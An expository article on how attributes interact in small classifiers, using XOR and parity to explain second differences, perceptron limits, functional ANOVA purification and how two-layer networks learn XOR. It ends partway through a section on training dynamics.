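# Exclusive-or and other interactions between attributes in small classifiers, and how explanations can expose them

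## Interactions, additive models and exclusive-or

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". The description consists of attributes, also called features, which are facts that vary from case to case, such as whether an email contains a link. A binary attribute is either 0 or 1. Classifiers with two or three binary attributes, x1, x2 and x3, are enough to show most of what matters about how attributes combine. Many classifiers compute a number, called the score, and return label 1 if the score is above a threshold and label 0 otherwise.

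Attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, take their simplest examples from film reviews, where "good" is praise and "not good" is the opposite. If we add "bad" and "not bad", the verdict is negative when exactly one of the words "not" and "bad" is present. This pattern is called exclusive-or, or XOR. It is the extreme case of an interaction because neither attribute has any effect once the other is averaged out.

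A truth table lists the label for every combination of inputs. Here is XOR next to its two better-behaved relatives, AND and OR:

| x1 | x2 | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

OR and XOR differ only in the bottom row. That one cell does a surprising amount of damage.

### Additive models and the second difference

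An additive model's score is a constant plus a function of x1 alone, a function of x2 alone, and so on for each attribute. *Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, gives two small tables of predicted house prices that differ in a single cell. Here x1 is 1 for a good location and x2 is 1 for a big house.

| Location (x1) | Size (x2) | Price without interaction | Price with interaction |
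|---|---|---|---|
| bad (0) | small (0) | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| bad (0) | big (1) | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| good (1) | small (0) | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| good (1) | big (1) | 300,000 | 400,000 |

All four predictions without interaction equal 150,000, plus 50,000 if the location is good and 100,000 if the house is big. In the other column, the same sum gives 300,000 for the big house in the good location, which is 100,000 too low. No other constant and increments fit that column, because the first three rows already determine all of them.

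The second difference measures the shortfall directly:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The second difference is the effect of size in a good location, f(1,1) − f(1,0), minus the effect of size in a bad one, f(0,1) − f(0,0). For the prices without interaction, it is 300,000 − 200,000 − 250,000 + 150,000 = 0. For the prices with interaction, it is 400,000 − 200,000 − 250,000 + 150,000 = 100,000. With two binary attributes, the score is additive if and only if the second difference is zero. If the score is additive, each single-attribute term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so everything cancels. If the second difference is zero, then f(1,1) equals f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0), which is the value an additive model would assign.

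The formula needs all four cells. Someone who starts at the small house in the bad location and changes one thing at a time sees only three, so the two columns look identical. Agricultural researchers met this problem long before machine learning. Tsang and colleagues trace factorial designs, experiments that cover every combination of the factors, to John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert's 19th-century work at the Rothamsted research station. In the 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher stressed that only such designs yield information about interactions, when many researchers still thought it best to investigate one question at a time.

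The increments of 50,000 and 100,000 describe changes from one particular house. A main effect is an average instead: the part of the output that depends on one attribute alone, averaged over the others. In the column with the interaction, the mean of the four prices is 250,000. Good locations average 300,000 and bad ones 200,000, so the main effect of location is plus or minus 50,000. Big houses average 325,000 and small ones 175,000, so the main effect of size is plus or minus 75,000. Adding these to the mean still misses every price by 25,000, too low for the big house in the good location and the small house in the bad one, too high for the other two. That remainder is the interaction. Its second difference is 25,000 four times over, the same 100,000 as before, so the two ways of writing the model agree about the interaction even though they split the rest differently. (The averages give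 the four kinds of house equal weight, and other weights would change the main effects.)

For larger sets of attributes, Tsang and colleagues give the usual formal definition. A function contains an interaction among a set of attributes if it cannot be written as a sum of functions that each leave out one attribute of the set. For two attributes, this means that the function is not a sum of a function of x1 and a function of x2. The order of an interaction is the number of attributes in it, so the house prices have an interaction of order two.

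### Exclusive-or and parity, one attribute at a time

Suppose the four inputs of XOR are equally frequent. Two of them have label 1, so a guess made without any information is right half the time. Knowing only x1 doesn't improve the guess. For either value of x1, one of the two remaining inputs has label 0 and the other has label 1, so the chance of label 1 is still 50%. By symmetry, the same is true of x2, although the two attributes together determine the label.

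The label of AND is 1 for a quarter of the inputs. Learning that x1 is 1 raises the chance of that label to 50%, and learning that x1 is 0 lowers it to zero. Checking the attributes one by one therefore shows that both are relevant to AND, whereas the same check on XOR makes both look irrelevant.

Parity extends exclusive-or to n attributes by making the label 1 when an odd number of them are 1. With three attributes, the inputs with label 1 are 100, 010, 001 and 111. If x1 is known to be 1 and x2 to be 0, the possible inputs are 100 and 101, which have different labels. For any n, if n − 1 attributes are fixed, changing the remaining one changes the number of ones by one and so flips the label. If all inputs are equally frequent, the chance of label 1 therefore stays at 50% until all n attributes are known. With ten attributes, knowing nine narrows the 1,024 possible inputs to two, but each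 label is still equally likely. A search through all 45 pairs and 120 triples of attributes would find none that predicts the label better than chance.

Whether three-attribute parity contains pairwise interactions depends on how an interaction is defined. Tsang and colleagues note that under their definition a higher-order interaction implies an interaction in each of its subsets. Here, the second difference in x1 and x2 is −2 when x3 is 0 and +2 when x3 is 1, so it is never zero. But its average over x3 is zero, so a method that averages over the remaining attributes will report no pairwise interaction. If an interaction means the part of the output that no sum of functions of fewer attributes can reproduce, three-attribute parity has only one interaction, of order three.

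### Why one threshold is not enough

If we treat the 0s and 1s in the truth tables as scores, the second difference is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR, so none of the three is additive. An additive score with a threshold can still reproduce AND and OR, and the interaction in their labels then comes entirely from the threshold. For example, x1 + x2 is above 1.5 only for AND's single positive input, and above 0.5 only for OR's three positive inputs.

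Nothing similar works for XOR. Suppose there were weights w1 and w2 and a threshold θ such that the label is 1 exactly when w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than θ. The four rows of the truth table then impose four conditions:

- Input (0,0) has label 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Input (1,0) has label 1, so w1 > θ.
- Input (0,1) has label 1, so w2 > θ.
- Input (1,1) has label 0, so w1 + w2 ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is at least zero, 2θ is at least θ, so w1 + w2 > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no such weights exist.

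The four inputs are the corners of a square, and XOR gives opposite corners the same label. The two diagonals cross at the centre, so a straight line separating one pair of corners from the other would need to have the centre on both sides. This is impossible, so XOR is not linearly separable. An additive score that replaces the weights with arbitrary functions of single attributes can't compute XOR either, whatever the threshold, because any function of one binary attribute is a constant plus a weight times that attribute.

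A single threshold can compute all but two of the 16 possible functions of two binary attributes. The exceptions are XOR and its complement, which gives label 1 when the attributes are equal. The share of functions that a single threshold can compute falls quickly as attributes are added, to 104 of 256 with three attributes and only 1,882 of 65,536 with four.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

The popular version of this result's history is wrong. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied a family of machines that they called perceptrons in recognition of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, who had built the early ones. A perceptron in their sense computes a number of partial predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on the input, then adds up the results with weights and compares the sum with a threshold. If any test were allowed, a perceptron could compute any yes-or-no function of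 the input, because one of the tests could be that function. Minsky and Papert therefore restricted the tests, for instance by limiting how many input points each could depend on, and asked what the machine could still compute.

Minsky and Papert had set out much of the theory two years earlier in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967). They defined the order of a yes-or-no function as the smallest k for which a perceptron can compute it with tests that each depend on at most k points. AND and OR have order 1, while XOR has order 2. A perceptron can compute XOR by checking whether x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 is above zero, which is true if and only if exactly one attribute is 1, but the product x1·x2 is a test that depends on both attributes. So even the modest claim that perceptrons cannot compute XOR is true only if each test depends on one attribute.

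Their main theorem on parity is that its order equals the number of inputs, so at least one test must depend on every point. The proof builds on a second argument for the two-attribute case. Swapping x1 and x2 leaves XOR unchanged, so if some pair of weights worked, the swapped pair would work too, and so would their average. With the averaged weights, the score would be one common weight times the number of ones. It would have to lie below the threshold for zero ones, above it for one and below it again for two, which is impossible for a straight line. For n attributes and tests of at most k points each, the same averaging turns the score into a polynomial of degree at most k in the number of ones. To compute parity, this polynomial must cross the threshold n times, but it can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n.

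Another problem is the size of the weights. If every test is an AND of some of the points, and odd inputs must score above 2 and even ones below 0, then with ten points the weight on the ten-way AND must exceed 1,024 in absolute value. The required size at least doubles with each additional point.

Exclusive-or also underlies the book's best-known geometric result, that a perceptron whose tests each cover only a small region cannot decide whether a figure is connected. The proof uses an elongated figure with two possible states at each end, drawn so that it is connected when exactly one end has been altered. No test covers both ends, so the score is additive in the two ends and its second difference is zero. A perceptron that classifies three of the four figures correctly must therefore misclassify the fourth.

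None of this is a theorem about neural networks in general. In the 1967 paper, Minsky and Papert described a machine with two layers of thresholds that computes parity, using only as many first-layer units (now called hidden units) as there are inputs. They added that two layers can compute any Boolean function, though most functions would require an impractically large machine. They were pessimistic about what such machines could do with properties like connectedness, but offered this as a conviction and a conjecture.

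People came to believe that neural networks cannot compute XOR, but the proof covered only single-layer perceptrons, as the lecture notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* explain. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, in *Social Studies of Science*, attributes the official reading, that researchers had to abandon the whole approach, to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with funds to allocate. The opposite mistake is to think that later training methods refuted the book. An undated forum comment under Minsky's name objects that almost all of the book concerns whether suitable weights exist, which no training method can change. That seems right, but the comment also warns that extra layers require exponentially more resources, and the 1967 construction shows that this is not true of parity.

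### What a list of important attributes leaves out

Explanations of classifiers often list the attributes that mattered and how much each one did. Tsang and colleagues found in 2021 that the most popular explanation methods all scored attributes individually and ignored the shared importance of groups. Their survey also covers several methods that do score groups.

Such a list can be correct in every entry and still not determine the rule. One simple measure of an attribute's importance is the share of inputs on which changing it changes the label. Both attributes score 50% for AND and 50% for OR, although AND and OR disagree on two of the four inputs. Both score 100% for XOR and for its complement, which gives the opposite label on every input. A person who wants a different decision from an XOR classifier, and who learns only that x1 scores 100%, knows that changing x1 would work but not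 which value of x1 goes with which label, since that depends on x2. The second difference of the labels, a single number for the pair of attributes, is different for all four rules. It is 1 for AND, −1 for OR, −2 for XOR and 2 for the complement of XOR.

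## When a joint effect is a pure interaction

The second difference is −2 for XOR and 1 for AND, so by this measure XOR is only twice as far from additive as AND. That gap seems too small, because each attribute of AND carries information on its own and neither attribute of XOR does. A nonzero second difference shows that an interaction exists, but not how much of the function it makes up. That share depends on how often each input occurs and on the scale of the output. Misreading a formula can make it seem to depend on the coding of the attributes as well.

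### The same function in two codings

When the attributes take the values 0 and 1, a single formula covers all four rows of XOR's truth table:

XOR = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

In x1 + x2 − 2x1x2, the coefficient of x1 is the effect of x1 when x2 is 0. When x2 is 1, the effect is 1 − 2 = −1. These two effects average to zero, so x1 has no main effect, and the same is true of x2.

Signed coding replaces each x with s = 2x − 1, which is −1 or +1. The product s1·s2 is then 1 if the attributes are equal and −1 if they differ, which gives

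XOR = (1 − s1·s2)/2

In signed coding, where each attribute is −1 or +1, no attribute appears alone in the formula for XOR. Zero lies halfway between the two values, so the coefficient of s1 reflects the effect of x1 averaged over both values of x2, which is zero for XOR. The difference between signed and 0/1 coding grows with the number of attributes. Three-attribute parity is (1 + s1·s2·s3)/2 in signed coding, but the 0/1 formula needs a term for each attribute, each pair and the triple. With ten attributes, the 0/1 formula has 1,023 terms, while the signed formula still has a constant and one product.

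AND is simply x1·x2, and OR is x1 + x2 − x1·x2. If we solve the 0/1 formula of XOR for the product and substitute it into both, we get

AND = (x1 + x2 − XOR)/2

OR = (x1 + x2 + XOR)/2

So AND and OR are both XOR plus main effects. In signed coding, the three functions are:

- AND = 1/4 + s1/4 + s2/4 + s1·s2/4
- OR = 3/4 + s1/4 + s2/4 − s1·s2/4
- XOR = 1/2 − s1·s2/2

The interactions in AND and OR are equal in size but opposite in sign, although Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) call them identical in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*.

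### Four contradictory descriptions of one function

A model with a separate table for each attribute and another for the pair can hide the same ambiguity even if nobody changes the coding. Lengerich and colleagues give four such models:

| Model | Constant | Term for x1 (at 0, at 1) | Term for x2 (at 0, at 1) | Joint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | −1 if both are 1, otherwise 0 |
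| B | −0.75 | +0.25, −0.25 | +0.25, −0.25 | +1 if at least one is 1, otherwise 0 |
| C | −0.25 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | +0.5 if they differ, otherwise 0 |
| D | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | +0.25 if they differ, −0.25 if they are equal |

All four models output 0.25 when the attributes differ and −0.25 when they are equal, but their terms suggest different descriptions. In A, x1 seems to raise the score, in B it seems to lower it, and in C and D it has no effect of its own. The joint term looks like a negative AND in A, an OR in B and an XOR in C and D. We can't determine which description is right from the predictions, so we need a definition to choose between them.

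### Functional ANOVA

Lengerich and colleagues define a pure interaction as variance in the outcome that no smaller set of attributes can describe. This is the principle behind functional ANOVA, short for functional analysis of variance, also known as the Hoeffding decomposition after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, who introduced it in 1948. It writes a function as a constant, plus a term for each attribute, plus a term for each pair, and so on up to the full set. For two independent attributes, the terms are:

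- f0 is the mean of f.
- f1(x1) is the mean of f for that value of x1, minus f0, and f2(x2) is the same for x2.
- f12(x1, x2) is what remains, f(x1, x2) − f0 − f1(x1) − f2(x2).

Every term except the constant has mean zero over each of its own attributes while the others stay fixed. In a 2×2 table of f12, each row and column therefore averages to zero. This makes the split between main effects and interaction unique, because moving an amount from a row into the main effect of x1 would make that row's mean nonzero.

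When the four inputs are equally frequent, the condition lets one cell determine the other three. If the cell for (0,0) contains c, its neighbours in the same row and column must contain −c, and the opposite corner must contain c. A pure interaction between two fair binary attributes is therefore a multiple of XOR's pattern, whatever the function. The number c is a quarter of the second difference, like the 25,000 left over in the house prices.

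*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) points out that functional ANOVA coincides with the Fourier expansion when attributes are binary and all inputs are equally frequent. The Fourier expansion writes a function as a weighted sum of parity functions, one for each subset of the attributes. In signed coding these are, up to sign, the products s1, s2, s1·s2 and so on, so the signed formulas above are already Fourier expansions. The weight of a product is the average, over all inputs, of that product times f. AND is 1 at only one of its four inputs, (1,1), where s1·s2 is also 1, so the weight of s1·s2 is 1/4.

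These products are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the variance of a function is the sum of the squared weights, leaving out the constant. For AND it is 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/16, and the interaction accounts for a third of it. For XOR it is 1/4, all of it interaction. This is the contrast that the second differences of 1 and −2 did not bring out. (Shares of variance of this kind are known as Sobol indices.)

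### Purification, step by step

To get from any of the four models to the functional ANOVA, Lengerich and colleagues use an algorithm that they call mass-moving. It subtracts the mean of each row of the joint table and adds it to the main effect for that row, does the same with the columns, and repeats until every mean is zero. It then moves the means of the main effects into the constant. Here it is on model A, with equal weights:

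| Stage | Joint term at 00, 01, 10, 11 | Term for x1 | Term for x2 | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, −1 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rows | 0, 0, +0.5, −0.5 | −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Columns | −0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Main effects | −0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The row for x1 = 1 starts with a mean of −0.5. Moving this mean into the term for x1 changes +0.25 to −0.25, so the term is now the same for both values of x1 and the apparent main effect disappears. The last line is model D, and the outputs are the same at every stage.

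With equal weights, one pass over the rows and columns is enough. Other weights may require several passes, although the first pass moved almost all of the mass in the simulations by Lengerich and colleagues. For higher-order interactions, the algorithm starts with the largest sets of attributes and works down to smaller ones.

### What purification changed in fitted models

Lengerich and colleagues applied the algorithm to boosted trees and GA2M models. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, and can contain pairwise interactions when each tree has two levels of splits. Training boosted trees gives no preference to main effects. Training a GA2M fits the main effects before adding selected pairs, which should leave less to purify.

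In the boosted trees for California house prices, the joint term for latitude and longitude seemed to put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This pattern came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, which the joint term had absorbed, and it disappeared after purification. Purification did not change the model's predictions, so the pattern would have misled only someone reading the joint term as an explanation.

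The main effects in models of intensive-care deaths changed too. In GA2M, the curve for age hardly changed, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value involved in many interactions, changed significantly. So some main effects had ended up in the joint terms, even though the training procedure was designed to keep them out.

The most sensitive case is COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and guides bail decisions. Lengerich and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending and to imitate the COMPAS score. Boosted trees with one split each, which can't contain interactions, gave many attributes a main effect with the opposite sign from the other models. The two-level trees agreed with the others much better once purified. But the size of the effects varied with the weights used for purification. Lengerich and colleagues write that the signs "occasionally"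 varied too, then deny it a few lines later. Whether they did matters a great deal to anyone checking if an attribute such as race raises the score.

Purification also changes how to interpret experiments on synthetic data. In 2016 Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can find interactions between genetic variants. One of their data sources, labelled "interaction only", used only the product x1·x2. For two binary attributes this is AND, and with fair attributes main effects make up two thirds of its variance. In another source, labelled "synergistic", the purified main effects are three times as large as in the first, while the interaction is the same size. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that, among interactions of equal strength, random forests favour those whose attributes have stronger main effects, whereas the original results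 had suggested that the forests are bad at finding interactions.

### Unequal frequencies

So far every input of XOR has been equally frequent. Suppose instead that x1 is a fair coin and x2 is independently 1 with probability 0.9. Since x2 is nearly always 1, the label x1 XOR x2 is nearly always the opposite of x1. Guessing the opposite of x1 is therefore right 90% of the time, while guessing from x2 alone is still right only half the time.

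Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, x1 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x2 is 1 with probability 0.9. Their XOR has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Its mean is 0.9 when x1 = 0 and 0.1 when x1 = 1, so in the functional ANOVA the main effect of x1 is ±0.4, with a variance of 0.16, or 64% of the total. The main effect of x2 is zero, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 0.09, or 36%. In general, if x2 is 1 with probability q, the main effect of x1 accounts for (2q − 1)² of the variance. At q = 0.99 this is 96%, and a search that ranks interactions by variance might well miss the pair.

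The second difference is still −2 because it depends only on the rule's four outputs, whereas the 36% also depends on the population to which the rule is applied. Lengerich and colleagues argue that the right weights are the true frequencies, which usually have to be estimated from limited data. Those weights are reasonable for describing how a model behaves on its usual cases. For a question about the rule itself, such as what the model would do if x2 became 0 more often, equal weights seem at least as good.

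### Correlated attributes

These calculations relied on the attributes being independent. Suppose instead that x1 and x2 are both fair but agree 90% of the time, so that 00 and 11 each have a frequency of 45% and 01 and 10 each have 5%. The function x1 + x2 is additive and has a mean of 1. Given x1 = 1, its mean is 1.9, because x2 is then probably 1 as well, so the recipe for independent attributes gives x1 a main effect of plus or minus 0.9. It does the same for x2. At (1,1) the terms add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8, but the function is 2, and the recipe counts the difference of −0.8 as an interaction.

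*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect for a linear function of two correlated, normally distributed attributes. Averaging over the cases that share the given value of x1 produces an interaction. The interaction disappears if one ignores the correlation when averaging over x2, or fixes x2 at a baseline value. However, ignoring the correlation means evaluating the model on combinations of attribute values that hardly ever occur.

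Generalized functional ANOVA, which goes back to work by Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007, keeps the real frequencies but changes the condition on the terms. An interaction between x1 and x2 must be uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone and every function of x2 alone, but the two main effects may be correlated with each other. Under this condition, x1 + x2 has no interaction, as it should.

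For binary attributes, Ferrere and colleagues found an explicit form of the terms. The interaction of a pair is a multiple of the parity pattern, +1 where the attributes agree and −1 where they differ, with each cell divided by its frequency. This works because taking the mean of a row multiplies each cell by its frequency, which leaves one +1 and one −1, and these cancel. In the example, the cells are in the ratio of 1 to −9. XOR has a mean of 0.1, so it deviates from its mean by −0.1 where the attributes agree and by 0.9 where they differ, which is the same ratio. XOR is therefore a pure interaction in the example, even though the attributes are strongly correlated.

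For AND, by contrast, the interaction now makes up one eleventh of the variance (0.0225 of 0.2475), down from a third when the attributes were independent. Its share is smaller because either attribute alone now nearly determines whether both are 1. The main effects account for the other ten elevenths, but this part can no longer be fully divided between the attributes. Each main effect has a variance of 0.0625, and the remaining 0.1 comes from their correlation and belongs to neither alone.

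Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, proved that such a decomposition exists and is unique under two conditions, roughly that no group of attributes determines another and that the dependence between groups is not too close to perfect. They add that requiring the terms to be uncorrelated is a choice, and that a different choice could lead to a different decomposition. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, extended the explicit form to continuous attributes, provided that every combination within a bounded range has a probability density above some positive minimum. Fitting coefficients is then enough to estimate the terms. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) explains TreeHFD, a 2025 algorithm that estimates the decomposition for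 tree ensembles from the trees and a sample of data.

A pure interaction is hard to identify when some combination of attribute values never occurs. If x1 means "the car is red" and x2 means "the car is blue", the input (1,1) is impossible. XOR, OR and x1 + x2 are equal on the three remaining inputs, so the same outputs fit both an additive model and a model with an interaction. Ferrere and colleagues consider this situation the most common one in practice. They acknowledge that it has no canonical decomposition, and they use a penalty that favours simple answers. Their results are easiest to interpret on a protein dataset that contains all 8,192 combinations of 13 binary attributes. Main effects and pairwise effects reproduced 93% of the variance of both a tree ensemble and a neural network on that dataset, compared with 66% on a larger protein dataset with 80 attributes.

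### Rescaling the output

Whether two inputs interact can also depend on the units of the output. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a driver who has to cover 100 km. Going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes at 40 km/h but only about 14 minutes at 60 km/h. The starting speed and the increase add up when the output is speed in kilometres per hour, but they interact when it is travel time in hours.

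Let g be a strictly increasing function, so that it changes the distances between outputs but never their order. An interaction is removable if some such g makes the second difference zero. For XOR the second difference after rescaling is

g(0) − g(1) − g(1) + g(0) = 2·(g(0) − g(1))

This is negative for every g, so no rescaling removes the interaction. The outputs don't have to be exactly 0 and 1 for this to hold. If raising x1 increases the score when x2 is 0 and decreases it when x2 is 1, it will still do so after any strictly increasing rescaling, so the two effects can't be equal.

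When a score resembles AND and each attribute always raises the output, if only slightly, new output values can always remove the interaction without changing the order of the outputs. The new values are 0 at (0,0), a at (0,1), b at (1,0) and a + b at (1,1), where a and b are positive and in the same order as the two middle outputs. These values are additive and preserve the original order. For example, replacing the house prices 150,000, 200,000, 250,000 and 400,000 with the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 3 removes the interaction completely.

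Exact AND, with outputs of 0 and 1, just misses this condition. Three of its outputs are tied, and g must map them to the same value, so the second difference after rescaling is g(1) − g(0), which is always positive. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases "borderline nonremovable". Breaking the ties, even very slightly, can make the interaction removable. For example, a logistic regression with log-odds of 10·x1 + 10·x2 − 15 is additive on the log-odds scale, but its probabilities are about 0, 0.007, 0.007 and 0.993. Their second difference is 0.98, almost that of AND. No additive score can approximate XOR in this way, even with a threshold, as the four contradictory inequalities showed.

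An interaction between two binary attributes is removable if its signed coefficient is smaller in absolute value than those of both main effects. In AND all three coefficients equal 1/4, which is exactly the border. In XOR the main effects are zero, so the interaction is not removable. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia Marques et al., 2014) reports a consistent result for the two main effects and the interaction in a 2×2 table: if the scale is unknown, the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable, even when it is a main effect. The coefficients used here are the equal-weight ones, so the biased coin, which turned 64% of XOR's variance into a main effect, does not make XOR's interaction removable.

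### Is a removable interaction real?

Psychologists have argued about this for decades. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) considered memory experiments in which the probability of a correct answer falls faster in one condition than in another. The researcher wants to measure the information in memory, but nobody knows the curve that relates it to this probability. Loftus drew four plausible curves. Two of them still gave faster forgetting in the same condition, one gave equal forgetting in both, and one gave faster forgetting in the other condition. So only crossover interactions, the kind found in XOR, support a conclusion about memory itself.

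If Loftus is right, much of the published evidence is weak. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable. Four of the 100 students and faculty members who answered their questionnaire recognised a removable interaction as such. A badly chosen scale can also produce interactions in the analysis. Domingue et al. (2022) warn that a mismatch between the outcome variable and the statistical model leads to many false positives.

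Others treat an interaction as specific to a scale. According to *Evaluation of removable statistical interaction for binary traits*, statisticians define an interaction as a departure from additivity on a given scale, so one that disappears on another scale was still present on the first. Lengerich and colleagues take this view of the product x1·x2, which contains an interaction, and its logarithm, log x1 + log x2, which does not. They see no paradox because these are two different functions.

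The second view seems better for classifiers. Loftus faced a hidden quantity behind an unknown curve, whereas anyone with access to a classifier's score can see the log-odds, the probability, the label and the functions that connect them. An analyst who checks the probabilities of the logistic regression above will find a strong interaction, while one who checks its log-odds will find none. Both are correct, but they will appear to contradict each other unless they state which output they used.

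## How small neural networks compute and learn exclusive-or

A single unit that adds up weighted attributes and applies a threshold cannot compute XOR, and rescaling its output does not help. Adding a layer of two hidden units between the attributes and the output is enough. Finding suitable weights by training is harder, because neither attribute alone predicts the label.

### Two hidden units

In the classic construction, one hidden unit outputs 1 if x1 + x2 is above 0.5, which is OR, and the other outputs 1 if x1 + x2 is above 1.5, which is AND. The output unit subtracts AND from OR and compares the result with 0.5. Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs) instead of hidden thresholds. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With ReLUs, XOR is

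ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Here are both networks on all four inputs:

| x1 | x2 | OR | AND | OR − AND | ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | ReLU network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer moves the inputs to new positions. If we plot the OR unit's output on the horizontal axis and the AND unit's on the vertical axis, the inputs 01 and 10 both land on (1,0), while 00 stays at (0,0) and 11 stays at (1,1). A straight line can now separate the two classes, with (1,0) on one side and the other two points on the other. In the ReLU network, 11 moves to (2,1) instead, and a straight line can still separate the classes.

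The second difference of a weighted sum of hidden units is the weighted sum of the units' second differences, so it can be used to find which units produce the interaction. OR contributes −1, and AND, with its weight of −1, contributes another −1, which gives XOR's −2. In the ReLU network, ReLU(x1 + x2) has a second difference of 0, so it is additive on these inputs, and the whole −2 comes from the other unit. Both units have the same incoming weights and differ only in their bias, the constant added before the ReLU.

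Quite different weights can produce the same truth table. In ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), one unit detects x1 without x2 and the other detects x2 without x1, so each contributes half of the interaction. This network matches the first ReLU network on the four inputs but not between them. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, the first network outputs 1 and this one outputs 0. Some weight changes don't affect the output for any input, such as multiplying a ReLU's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10.

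### Parity with n hidden units

Let k be the number of attributes that equal 1. Parity of n attributes is then

ReLU(k) − 2·ReLU(k − 1) + 2·ReLU(k − 2) − …

and so on, with alternating signs, up to ReLU(k − n + 1). The first unit makes the sum rise by 1 with each additional 1 in the input. Once k passes 1, the next unit turns the rise into an equally steep fall, the one after that turns it back into a rise, and the output zigzags between 0 and 1. For three attributes that are all 1, the sum is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. No output weight exceeds 2 in absolute value, whereas a weighted sum of ANDs of the attributes needs a weight of −512 to produce the same 0s and 1s for ten attributes.

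Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026), in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*, prove that n ReLUs suffice, using a slightly different construction. They set every incoming weight to 1 and choose the biases so that each additional 1 in the input switches on exactly one more unit. They can then set the output weights one at a time, each correcting the output for one value of k, the number of 1s in the input.

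Their trained networks did worse than the construction. A network with 10 hidden units failed to learn parity of 10 attributes, and one with 16 units similarly fell short. The training data contained every possible input, so the problem was the search for weights rather than a lack of examples. However, the search was short. For ten attributes, each pass through the data was a single training step, and training ended after 5,000 steps, or sooner if the loss had not improved for 200. Long periods without progress are expected when training on parity, so waiting longer before stopping might have helped.

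### Why training starts slowly

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, a measure of the network's errors. In signed coding, the attributes s1 and s2 are each +1 or −1, and the label y is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are equal, so y = −s1·s2. In a model without hidden units whose weights start at zero, the change in the weight of s1 is proportional to the average of y·s1, which equals the average of −s2. This average is zero if all inputs are equally frequent. The same is true for the weight of s2, so both weights stay at zero.

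A hidden ReLU changes this because its incoming weights receive a gradient only from inputs on which it is active. Suppose a unit has a positive output weight and is active mostly when s1 is +1. When s1 is +1, the label is −s2, so training pushes the unit's weight on s2 down. The unit can learn about s2 only because it already depends on s1.

Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, calculates this gradient for an input with d signed attributes, of which only two matter. Near the start of training, for a unit with a positive output weight, it amounts to

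rate of change of w1 = −c·w2

rate of change of w2 = −c·w1

where w1 and w2 are the unit's weights on the relevant attributes and c is a positive constant. If both weights are zero, nothing happens. If they are small, the difference w1 − w2 grows exponentially while the sum w1 + w2 shrinks, so the unit turns towards opposite weights on the two attributes. For a unit with a negative output weight, the minus signs disappear and the unit turns towards equal weights.

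In a randomly initialized unit with d inputs, the weight on each relevant input is typically about 1/√d of the length of the whole weight vector, or 1% for d = 10,000. A function such as s1 + s1·s2 is easier to learn than s1·s2 alone because the network can learn the main effect of s1 first and then build on it to learn the interaction. The merged-staircase property makes this idea precise. Greedily grown decision trees depend on main effects in much the same way.

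### Finding features, then balancing them

Glasgow proves that standard training still succeeds on exclusive-or. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs. Minibatch stochastic gradient descent trains both layers at once, estimating the gradient from a fresh batch of random examples at each step. The proof divides training into two phases.

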